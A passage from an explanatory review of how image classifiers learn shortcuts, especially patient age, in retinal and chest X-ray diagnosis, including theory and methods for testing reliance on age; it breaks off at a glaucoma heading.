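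**Phase II** takes up most of training. An example with margin $m$ affects the weights in proportion to $1/(1 + e^{m})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once age gives typical patients large margins, their photographs have almost no further effect on training, even though they show the lesions too. Atypical patients still have a strong effect, but they are few, so learning of the lesion pattern slows exponentially.

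*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses a related effect, gradient starvation, to explain why networks that classify textures often learn from a few coarse patterns, even though the many fine patterns predict the label better.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as the number of inputs $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough examples to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. But their proof requires a shortcut so strong that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. In the worked example from the previous section, one patient in five was an exception, so the theorem would not apply.

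When the share of exceptions is fixed, the weight on age should eventually stop growing, because the exceptions' errors come to balance the remaining gains on typical patients. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the lesion pattern then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of patients are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Simulations with enough exceptions were consistent with this. Several neurons learned the XOR pattern around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other neurons continued to encode the shortcut.

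This suggests that at a hospital where one patient in five is an exception, the network would learn the lesions late, and the hospital might stop training before then. Developers often end training when accuracy on held-out images levels off. That could happen when the network has learned only age, because the held-out images have the same skew.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw the same order of learning in networks that classified coloured handwritten digits. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, which fits the account based on memorisation. Smaller batches (fewer images per training step) weakened it. Their theory also predicts that small batches favour the correct feature, but it assumes that separate parts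 of the network already handle the two features.

### When a better rule is worth its cost

These results depend on one feature being simpler than another, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses "simple" in several ways that are not equivalent. *Position* (2026) distinguishes two. In one, networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. In the other, they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper adds that the real bias may be towards patterns that are common in the training data, if nature or the way people collect data makes those patterns simple.

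Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ photographs to someone who already has the photographs. One could first send a rule $p$ that predicts the labels, and then whatever information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message is

$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

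where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The second part is the familiar logarithmic loss, in bits.

The description of the rule is a one-off cost, while the cost of the labels grows with every photograph. Suppose the age rule takes $L_{\text{age}}$ bits to describe and $c_{\text{age}}$ bits per label, and the lesion rule takes $L_{\text{lesion}}$ and $c_{\text{lesion}}$. The two messages are equally long when

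$$L_{\text{age}} + N c_{\text{age}} = L_{\text{lesion}} + N c_{\text{lesion}}$$

which gives

$$N = \frac{L_{\text{lesion}} - L_{\text{age}}}{c_{\text{age}} - c_{\text{lesion}}}$$

The lesion rule and the age rule give messages of equal length when the number of photographs equals the extra bits needed to describe the lesion rule divided by the bits it saves per photograph. If the lesion rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per photograph, that number is 2,000/0.05 = 40,000. With fewer photographs, the age rule gives the shorter message.

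These numbers are invented, but they show that the network needs more data to learn the lesions when age and disease are more strongly linked. If the lesion rule is perfect, a saving of 0.05 bits means that age gives the wrong answer for about one patient in 180. If age is wrong for one patient in five, as in the earlier worked example, the saving is 0.72 bits, and about 2,800 photographs are enough.

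The margin-based account also implies that more data can help, even with the same skew. Each added exception makes memorising harder, while the lesion rule becomes no harder to fit.

More data can also do harm if lesions do not fully determine the labels. A network could then predict the labels better by also recognising the clinic, as the pneumonia classifier described earlier recognised the hospital system. If the only clues to the clinic were faint camera marks, a rule that used both the lesions and the clinic would take many bits to describe. The better predictions would save enough bits to offset the longer rule only on a large dataset, and the resulting classifier could fail at a clinic with a new camera. Under this theory, there can be a range of dataset sizes large enough to rule out the simple shortcut but too small for training to favour the complicated one.

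Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. One test included a simple shortcut, the colour of the digit, and the other a complicated one, small watermarks at the edge of the image. With more training images, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in the first test, and from shape to the watermark in the second. Marty and colleagues also predicted the dataset size at which each switch would happen, and across their experiments these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

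The theory is less helpful in explaining why age would be the simpler rule. To estimate how much information it takes to describe a rule, the researchers trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the networks had fully learned the rule. A simple rule is therefore, by definition, one that a network learns from few examples. The estimate also depends on what the network learned beforehand, so training it first on other images could let it learn to recognize lesions from fewer examples.

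The theory also treats each rule as using entirely separate features. Real networks changed over gradually and used both features near the crossover.

### When equal margins are not enough

Puli and colleagues' theorem suggests that a network with equal margins would stop relying on age. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the reliance can persist even when the loss controls the margins.

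Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one photograph changes the score of another. For photographs $x$ and $x'$ and a network $f$, it is the product of two gradients:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of scores across the dataset that the network learns independently of one another. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

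Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data form clusters. When the cluster averages have similar magnitude, patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In the earlier table of 2,000 patients, the old diseased and young healthy patients each make up 40% of the data, while the old healthy and young diseased patients each make up 10%. If the photographs cluster into these four groups, the network first learns the patterns of the two large ones, in which age matches disease status.

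The imbalance can remain after training has finished. When the averages $\mu_k$ of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take averages of length 1. With no variance, clusters of 40% and 10% both get a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.4, the larger cluster gets 0.5 and the smaller one 0.2. The large clusters thus have more influence only if patients within a cluster differ from one another.

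The researchers then added the penalty on large scores from the formula above. When a network is trained on squared error, the penalty shrinks all the weights without changing their relative sizes. With the logarithmic loss, a very strong penalty leads to the same relative sizes as squared error. Since training on squared error can also lead a network to rely on the shortcut, the researchers conclude that large margins are not the only cause of this reliance.

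This result is consistent with the theorem on equal margins because the two concern different data. In Puli and colleagues' problem, the lesion signal is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so a linear model can give every patient the same margin by using the lesion alone, and minimising squared error leads to the same solution. In Lim and colleagues' problem, all measurements vary within a cluster, including any measure of the disease. A linear model then cannot give every patient the same margin, and it can reduce its error by also using age, much as in the earlier case where age adds real information. Haemorrhages vary in size, shape and contrast, so real photographs are probably closer to Lim and colleagues' data. That may be one reason margin control improved the benchmark results without solving the problem.

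Lim and colleagues also tested a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-18, on Waterbirds and CelebA. Labels based on the shortcut matched the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel better than the true labels did, as the theory predicts. But they had found these labels by looking at the network's predictions, so the test does not show that the kernel could have been used to find the shortcut in advance.

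### From small models to retinal networks

None of these four studies used medical images, and their proofs concern models much simpler than a retinal classifier. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers a two-layer network with one true feature and one shortcut, and they say that extending it to three or more layers would be difficult. Lim and colleagues' proofs are for linear networks. Puli and colleagues' theorem on equal margins requires fewer weights than examples, while a retinal classifier may have millions of weights and be trained on only a few thousand photographs. With more weights than examples, many solutions can give equal margins, and some may use age.

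*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer training method. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones, whereas the idealised method learns them all at the same speed. This kind of simplicity bias therefore depends on the training method. Removing it may not reduce reliance on shortcuts, however, and the paper discusses evidence that faster learning can increase that reliance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* proposes another approach, based on the strongest components of what a network learns, and reports that it gets networks to use the vehicle half of Shah and colleagues' images.

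More than one of these mechanisms could operate in the same classifier, but they would have different effects. If the hospital's network had memorised its exceptions, it would label the young diseased patients in the training set correctly but fail on new ones like the 28-year-old. If learning age had suppressed learning about lesions, the network would mislabel many of the young diseased patients even in the training set. If the hospital had too few photographs, adding more with the same skew would reduce the errors on young patients.

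## What medical classifiers have been found to use

Researchers have to infer from a retinal classifier's behaviour whether it relies on lesions or age, because they cannot tell from its weights. They can, for instance, compare its errors in different groups of patients or alter the images. Studies of retinopathy have not yet answered the question, but some studies of X-rays have found classifiers using cues that have nothing to do with disease.

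### Uneven results in three retinopathy networks

Fernandes and colleagues trained three networks on the same Brazilian photographs and tested each on 498 other photographs, 81 of which came from patients aged 50 or under. They also trained each type of network to distinguish these patients from older ones. The figures are AUCs.

| Network | Retinopathy, all patients | Retinopathy, 50 or under | Retinopathy, over 50 | Telling the age groups apart |
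|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.943 | 0.971 | 0.938 | 0.905 |
| DINOv2 | 0.883 | 0.801 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| Swin V2 | 0.910 | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.879 |

DINOv2 did almost 10 points worse on the younger patients. ConvNeXt V2 did slightly better on them, although it was trained on the same photographs and could recognise age about as well. The mix of ages in the data therefore can't explain the gap by itself.

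The gap may also be partly chance. About 17% of the test images showed referable disease. If the share was the same among the 81 images from younger patients, only about 14 of those showed it, and the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 would be about 0.07. AUCs for such small groups can be erratic. In the same test, all three networks scored 1.000 on 40 images from obese patients.

Even a reliable gap in AUC would reveal little about reliance on age, because AUC within an age group compares patients of similar age. The classifier in the earlier worked example combined age with a lesion cue that was right 75% of the time. Its AUC is 0.75 among both old and young patients, so there is no gap, yet it classifies every old patient as diseased and every young patient as healthy. This strong dependence on age appears only when one applies the same threshold to everyone and counts the missed cases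 and false alarms at each age.

Fernandes and colleagues also tried to separate the disease from the patient's other characteristics. They built a network that turns a photograph into two lists of numbers, one for predicting retinopathy and one for predicting a chosen characteristic, such as age. During training, they added noise to one list, generated a new image from the result, and penalised the network if the other list changed. The network also had to reconstruct the original photograph from the two lists, which discouraged it from discarding detail.

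When Fernandes and colleagues separated retinopathy from age, the AUC of ConvNeXt V2 for retinopathy fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The network raised fewer false alarms but missed more disease. They think the original network may have relied on age. The result for Swin V2 weakens that explanation. Its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.88 when they separated retinopathy from insurance status, which Swin V2 had been unable to predict anyway (AUC 0.42). The new design seems to lower the AUC even when there is almost nothing to remove, so part of the 0.07 drop for ConvNeXt V2 may come from the design itself.

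The effects on fairness were just as mixed. Separating out age narrowed ConvNeXt V2's gap between age groups from 4 points to 1, but its gap between insured and uninsured patients grew from 3 points to 21. When the researchers separated retinopathy from sex, DINOv2 improved from 0.88 to 0.90 and its age gap shrank by 8 points, although it could barely predict sex (AUC 0.53). They report no version of DINOv2 with age separated out, which would have been the most direct check on the largest age gap in the study.

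### A system trained on older eyes

The invented hospital's classifier failed on a 28-year-old. *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tan-Torres, Praveen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real test, on 321 patients aged 18 to 45 at a clinic for young people with diabetes in New Delhi. Nearly all of them had type 1 diabetes. Google had developed the model on more than a million images from people whose average age was above 50.

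Young retinas often have a sheen, a shiny reflection around the centre of the retina and along the vessels. A system trained mostly on older eyes might mistake this sheen for signs of disease, such as cotton wool spots or hard exudates, the deposits that leaking vessels leave behind.

The system's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy (the share of diseased eyes it flagged) remained high, at 97.6% in patients aged 18 to 25 and 94.0% in those aged 26 to 45. Chance could easily explain the difference. The system missed seven eyes, which works out to one in the younger group and six in the older. All seven showed sheen, but so did 94% of all the images, so this would happen by chance about two times in three.

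Specificity, the share of eyes without the condition that the system cleared, did differ, at 97.9% in the younger group and 92.1% in the older. Reliance on age would produce more false alarms in older patients, but the older group's larger share of borderline eyes could explain the difference on its own. Mild retinopathy counted as a negative in this comparison, and it made up 25% of the older group's negatives and 8% of the younger group's.

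The system did less well on diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, where its sensitivity was 79.0% in the younger group and 77.5% in the older. Labelling errors may partly explain this. The graders had only flat photographs and identified the condition by hard exudates near the centre of the retina, but two ophthalmologists who reviewed the images concluded that sheen can be mistaken for exudates. Some of the patients the system appeared to miss may therefore not have had the condition. Checking this would require optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section.

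Tan-Torres and colleagues showed that a system trained mainly on older eyes can still find retinopathy in young ones. They tested nobody over 45, so their study doesn't show whether the system does better or worse on the ages it mostly trained on. A high average age in the training data also doesn't mean that age predicted the label, since the young patients may have been few but no less likely to have the disease.

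Another system gave weaker results in even younger patients. *CHILDSTAR* reports a test of Cybersight AI on 1,274 people aged 3 to 26 with diabetes in Dhaka. Sensitivity was 84.2% for referable retinopathy and 75.5% for retinopathy of any severity. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 67.8% to 100%, a width that corresponds to only about 19 patients with referable retinopathy. The test included no older patients for comparison, so the lower figures could reflect the patients' age, the photographs, or the system's general ability.

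### Age inside predictions of blood pressure

Researchers have also trained networks to estimate blood pressure, blood sugar and other risk factors for heart disease from images of the retina. Many of these factors vary with age and sex, which are far easier to estimate from the retina. Gerrits and colleagues therefore asked how much of their networks' success came from recognising age and sex.

The researchers first fitted simple formulas that used only a person's actual age and sex. Networks given photographs of the retina predicted blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, better than these formulas did. The formulas were better at predicting body fat and testosterone.

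They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, within age bands. For systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, $R^2$ was 0.40 over all ages, between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger bands, and 0.04 in people over 50. For HbA1c, it was 0.34 over all ages, 0.06 in people over 50, and −0.14 in the youngest band, where predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

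Part of this drop occurs because there is less variation to explain within an age band. If blood pressure rises with age, people in one band differ less from each other than people of all ages do. Training separate networks for each age band would have been a stronger test, but Gerrits and colleagues considered it unfeasible. They did train separate networks for each sex, which produced the testosterone result described earlier. The effect was weaker for body fat, where a network trained on a random half of the data reached 0.40, while networks trained on women alone and men alone reached 0.23 and 0.07.

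Age is not necessarily a shortcut here, since its link with blood pressure may also hold in the clinic. But the headline figure is misleading for a doctor who already knows the patient's age, because the network's output partly reflects that age.

### Errors that follow age in chest X-rays

A classifier that depends on age should miss more disease in the young and raise more false alarms in the old. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in two large collections of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in one collection and an enlarged heart in the other.

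The researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data and recorded the error on each image, $|p - y|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease and $y$ is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. The average error fell steadily with age among diseased patients and rose with age among healthy ones. Across age groups, the correlation between age and average error was below −0.9 for diseased patients and above 0.9 for healthy ones. Because these correlations use averages, they show that the trend is close to a straight line, but the errors for individual patients may still be widely scattered around it.

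With the logarithmic loss, $|p - y|$ also measures how strongly an image pulls on the weights. It is the $1/(1+e^m)$ in the previous section's account of how networks learn age first. After one pass, therefore, older diseased patients already had less influence on training than younger ones. A network that learns age before lesions would produce this pattern.

The trend remained after full training. Kurian and colleagues applied one threshold to all patients and estimated how the log odds of a positive result changed with each year of age, separately for patients with the disease ($s^+$) and without it ($s^-$). They averaged the two and expressed the result as a change per decade:

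$$\Delta = e^{10\,(|s^+| + |s^-|)/2} - 1$$

For effusion, $s^+$ was 0.0135 and $s^-$ was 0.0189, which gives 17.6% per decade, compared with about 32% for an enlarged heart. Suppose the effusion network detected 70% of cases in 30-year-olds and raised a false alarm for 10% of healthy 30-year-olds. With these values of $s^+$ and $s^-$, it would detect 80% of cases in 70-year-olds and raise a false alarm for 19% of healthy 70-year-olds.

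Kurian and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the networks rely too much on age. That is plausible, but two other explanations fit. The networks may be correctly using a real link between age and the disease, which would also make their errors follow age. Or they may not be using age at all, and their errors may follow age because young patients have milder disease, which is harder to see, and healthy old people's hearts look more like diseased ones.

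Much of the trend seems to have been avoidable. When the researchers added a penalty during training to discourage it, the change per decade fell by about 35% for an enlarged heart and 56% for effusion, averaged over tests with different mixes of ages. AUC fell by only 0.34 and 0.15 percentage points, so the networks could evidently rank patients almost as well while depending much less on age. Finding out whether the remaining trend is a fault or a medical fact would require comparing patients of different ages whose disease is equally severe.

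### Markers, positions and hospitals

The clearest demonstration of a shortcut in medical images involves Covid-19 rather than age. In the first year of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks by the same methods. They trained them on 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients, mostly taken from figures in scientific publications, and more than 112,000 X-rays of people without the disease, all from a single American hospital.

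Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding. The skew in the worked example is milder, because one in every five patients is an exception.

The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for the loss. Simpler networks, which might have been less likely to pick up irrelevant detail, lost just as much. The loss also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 on the X-ray, so it was not due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

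To find out what the networks used instead, the researchers produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

The researchers then swapped the letters on two X-rays, one positive for Covid-19 and one negative. The network's odds of Covid-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the Covid-19 images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. As a control, they made each kind of change with 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect.

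These interventions are stronger evidence than a performance gap because they changed only the letters or the position of the shoulders. They show that the networks responded to these cues, but not how much each cue contributed to overall accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, because half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and some of the rest could also have come from shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. They measured the drop at the new hospitals, but not how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

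Networks trained on images from a single region, Valencia, also did badly elsewhere. The positive and negative cases in those images still came from separate collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later examined several Covid-19 collections with networks that were each designed to respond to one cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the cue is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the cases in COVIDx, a popular collection put together by computer scientists, but neither did so in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not look for.

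Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict diet instead of disease from knee X-rays. The networks had to tell whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, although a knee X-ray presumably shows no direct evidence of either. According to Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, the study used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five sites, along with answers the patients gave when they joined. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

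Since there was no disease feature to find, any score above 0.5 must have come from proxies. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in equipment and clinical site markers among these proxies, and reports that a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success, because when one was removed, the network would learn another that it had previously ignored.

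Some of these proxies may not be shortcuts in the strict sense. If women avoid beer more often than men, and a knee X-ray reveals the patient's sex, the part of the prediction based on sex might work at other hospitals too, but a network that had learned which site treated more beer drinkers would fail there. An AUC doesn't show how much a network relies on each.

The knee networks also came with saliency maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious. So a map can highlight parts of a knee even when the knee does not contain the answer. For the same reason, if a retinal classifier's map highlights blood vessels, that is poor evidence that the classifier relies on haemorrhages, especially as the vessels also show signs of age.

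### How often the shortcut is age

Cues from the way an image was made, or from earlier treatment, are prominent among the shortcuts that medical classifiers are known to use. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites classifiers that recognised a collapsed lung from chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat it, and hip fracture classifiers that used the identity of the scanner. No published count shows how often medical classifiers rely on age and how often on the scanner or the hospital. Most studies of machine learning in medical imaging don't test for shortcuts, so even a complete list of known cases would mainly reflect where researchers had looked.

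Such cues are easier to expose than age. A researcher can cut a letter out of one X-ray and paste it into another, but nobody can make a retina 30 years younger without changing anything else. Age also tends to vary with other cues. In the Covid-19 collection whose normal images all came from children, a classifier that used any difference between children's and adults' X-rays, even in the radiation settings, would have appeared to rely on age when age groups were compared. An Allen School article on the Covid-19 work quotes DeGrave's hypothetical example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers the disease from that.

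Researchers have therefore isolated age in only a few cases, including the glaucoma audit and the chest X-rays with artificially skewed ages introduced in the first section. In these cases, as in the Covid-19 and knee studies, the cue correlated with the label because of how the data was assembled, and held-out images from the same source had the same correlation.

A network may not rely on age even when the disease it detects becomes more common with age. Sharma found this with cataract, a clouding of the lens. In one public collection, a patient's age and sex alone predicted cataract with an AUC of 0.725, while three retinal networks reached about 0.97. When Sharma compared 307 eyes with cataract to cataract-free eyes from patients of the same age, age and sex no longer helped predict cataract, but the networks still reached 0.955 to 0.961. A cataract blurs the whole photograph, so it is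 at least as easy to detect as age, and age adds little information.

For diabetic eye disease, the same collection provides only weak evidence of a shortcut. Removing the information about age and sex from the networks' features lowered the AUC for the label "diabetes" by 0.012 or 0.013 in all three networks, about as much as for cataract. Sharma did not repeat the comparison with patients of the same age for this label. The loss could come from a shortcut, or from signs of diabetes in the retina that resemble signs of age.

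## How to test whether a model uses age

The diabetes result shows that a loss of accuracy after removing age information is hard to interpret. Finding age information in a network is also not enough to show that the model uses it, because the information may have no effect on the predictions.

### Encoding and reliance

A typical network first turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features. Its last layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The network encodes age if its features contain information about age, and it relies on age if it uses that information to produce the score.

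To measure how well a network encodes age, researchers usually freeze the trained network, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to estimate the patient's age. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the new layer must succeed if the model relies on age, but that its success does not prove the model does. They compare the procedure to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but may raise any number of false alarms.

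Suppose a network computes only two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and have the same variance. Its disease score is $x_1 + x_2$, and the patient's age is a linear function of $x_1 - x_2$. A new last layer trained to predict age can then recover it exactly, even though the disease score is uncorrelated with age.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes comparing the weights used to predict disease with those used to predict age. In the example, the disease weights, (1, 1), are at right angles to the age weights, (1, −1). If they pointed in similar directions, the disease score would draw on the same information as the age estimate. The comparison can mislead when some features vary more than others. If $x_1$ varied more than $x_2$, the disease score would tend to rise with age even though the weights were at right angles.

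Glocker and colleagues showed that a patient's race can be estimated from a network's features even when the network never learned to use race in diagnosis. They took networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained new last layers to recognise race, which gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. The same method gave 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to diagnose X-rays at all. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.

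In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well a network's features encoded each of 24 patient characteristics and, separately, how much a classifier used each one. To measure use, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, retrained the last layer, and recorded how much the classifier's AUC fell. Across six networks and ten findings, sex could be predicted from the features with an average AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.77, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. Age was both easy to predict and useful to the classifier, whose AUC fell by 0.012 when age was removed.

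The strength of the link between a characteristic and a finding accounted for about half the variation in these losses. Age and race had about the same average link with the findings, but the loss from removing age was eight times as large as the loss from removing race. Kim and colleagues note that the link for race came from a few findings and largely reflected other diseases.

In other circumstances, the amount of encoding can be informative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many chest X-ray models with different settings on data from one Boston hospital. Models whose features encoded more about age tended to have a larger gap in error rates between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. For the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. These models all learned from the same data, so the link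 between age and the label was the same for each, whereas Kim and colleagues compared characteristics whose links with the labels differed.

### Varying how much age a model encodes

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing, compares many versions of the same model trained on the same data. They make some versions encode more information about age than others, then check whether this affects how evenly the errors are spread across ages.

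To do this, they add a second output to the network, which estimates age from the same features as the disease output. Each training step then changes the weights $w$ of the shared layers by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \gamma\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{age}}$ is the error of the age estimate and $\gamma$ sets its influence. At $\gamma = 0$ the shared layers train as they would in an ordinary classifier. A positive $\gamma$ makes the features more informative about age. A negative $\gamma$ reverses the slope, so each step makes the age estimate worse.

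Brown and colleagues trained five models with each of 25 values of $\gamma$. To measure how strongly each model encoded age, they froze its features and trained a new output to estimate age from them. The error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to estimate age, to 13.6 years, for guessing the average age. To measure how unevenly each model performed across ages, they used the average slope $(|s^+| + |s^-|)/2$, which also appears in Kurian and colleagues' formula. It is zero if the rates of detection and false alarms neither rise nor fall with age.

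The test result is the rank correlation between the error in estimating age from each model and the unevenness of that model's own errors. It is 1 if the two measurements put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. A larger error in the age estimate means weaker encoding of age, so a negative correlation means that models encoding less age had more even errors, which is the sign of a shortcut.

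Brown and colleagues checked whether the test gives sensible results by running it on the original X-rays for fluid around the lungs, the version with artificially skewed ages, and a version in which patients with and without the condition had similar ages.

| Training data | Average age gap | Mean AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
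| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test gave a strong signal where the researchers had created a shortcut and none where they had removed the age gap. It also gave a weak but significant signal in the original data, where the gap was only three years. The AUC would not have revealed any of this, since it was highest for the skewed data.

The same experiment shows why measuring how well a model encodes age is not enough. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The disparity averaged 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on skewed data.

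Brown and colleagues also tested a model that recognises acne in photographs of skin. Reducing how strongly the model encoded age did not reliably make its errors more even. A shortcut had seemed likely because the data had the 18.6-year age gap mentioned earlier, the model encoded age strongly, and its errors were even more uneven than with the skewed X-rays. They suggest the uneven errors may have other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or less reliable labels for those patients.

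This negative result is not clear-cut. The rank correlation was −0.177 for acne, just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$), and −0.224 for the original X-rays, which was significant ($p = 0.02$). The two correlations are close, but only the second counts as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues say the test shows only whether the training procedure produces a statistically detectable shortcut, not how strong or harmful that shortcut is.

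The test also defines a shortcut more broadly than the earlier definition, as any effect of age that makes error rates vary with age without considerably improving performance, even if the link between age and the disease is real. A classifier that correctly treats age as a risk factor also has error rates that vary with age, so the tester has to measure how much accuracy the classifier loses as its encoding of age weakens, using images without the training data's skew.

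The tester needs the training data, the patients' ages and enough computing power to train the model repeatedly. The values of $\gamma$ must produce models that vary widely in how strongly they encode age, and there must be enough patients of every age to measure the errors reliably. The test therefore suits a developer better than a hospital that has bought a finished classifier.

### Removing age and comparing patients of the same age

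One way to test a trained network is to remove age from its features and measure how much accuracy the disease classifier loses, as Kim and colleagues did. A loss has two possible explanations. Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, changes the optic disc, and so does ageing. The classifier may use signs of age as a shortcut because the glaucoma patients in its training data were older. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble those of ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap, so that removing age also removes part of the evidence of disease.

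Sharma's test compares patients of the same age to tell whether a model uses age as a shortcut or whether the signs of age and disease overlap in the images. Age cannot predict the diagnosis among these patients, so if the model uses a shortcut, removing age information should not hurt its performance. If the signs overlap, removing age information should still hurt performance.

The first step is to find the direction in which the features change with age. Let $x$ be the list of features for a photograph and $\mu$ an average over patients. The direction is

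$$d_a = \mu(x \mid \text{age} \ge 60) - \mu(x \mid \text{age} < 60)$$

and the difference between the averages for the two sexes gives a similar direction, $d_s$. Sharma adjusts the two directions so that they have length 1 and lie at right angles, makes them the rows of a matrix $D$, and removes them from every photograph:

$$\tilde{x} = (I - D^{\top} D)\,x$$

Suppose there are only two features and age is the only direction to remove. If the features average (3, 1) in older patients and (1, 1) in younger ones, the age direction is the difference, (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. Removing it sets the first feature to zero in every photograph and leaves the second unchanged.

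A simple classifier then learns to detect the disease again from the reduced features. The change in AUC is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}(\text{after removal}) - \mathrm{AUC}(\text{before removal})$$

which is negative if removal does harm. Removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, even if they have nothing to do with age or sex. Sharma therefore reassigns the ages and sexes among the patients at random, removes the directions that result, and uses the average loss as a baseline.

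The next step is to pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Sharma repeats the whole procedure on these pairs alone and calculates the excess over the baseline:

$$E = \Delta_{\text{matched}} - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\Delta_{\text{matched}}^{(k)}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{matched}}^{(k)}$ is the change after the $k$-th random reassignment. Because a single set of pairs might be unrepresentative, Sharma repeats this for 20 different sets. An excess loss in nearly all of them suggests an overlap. An excess near zero suggests that the original loss came from a shortcut.

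### What the test found in glaucoma

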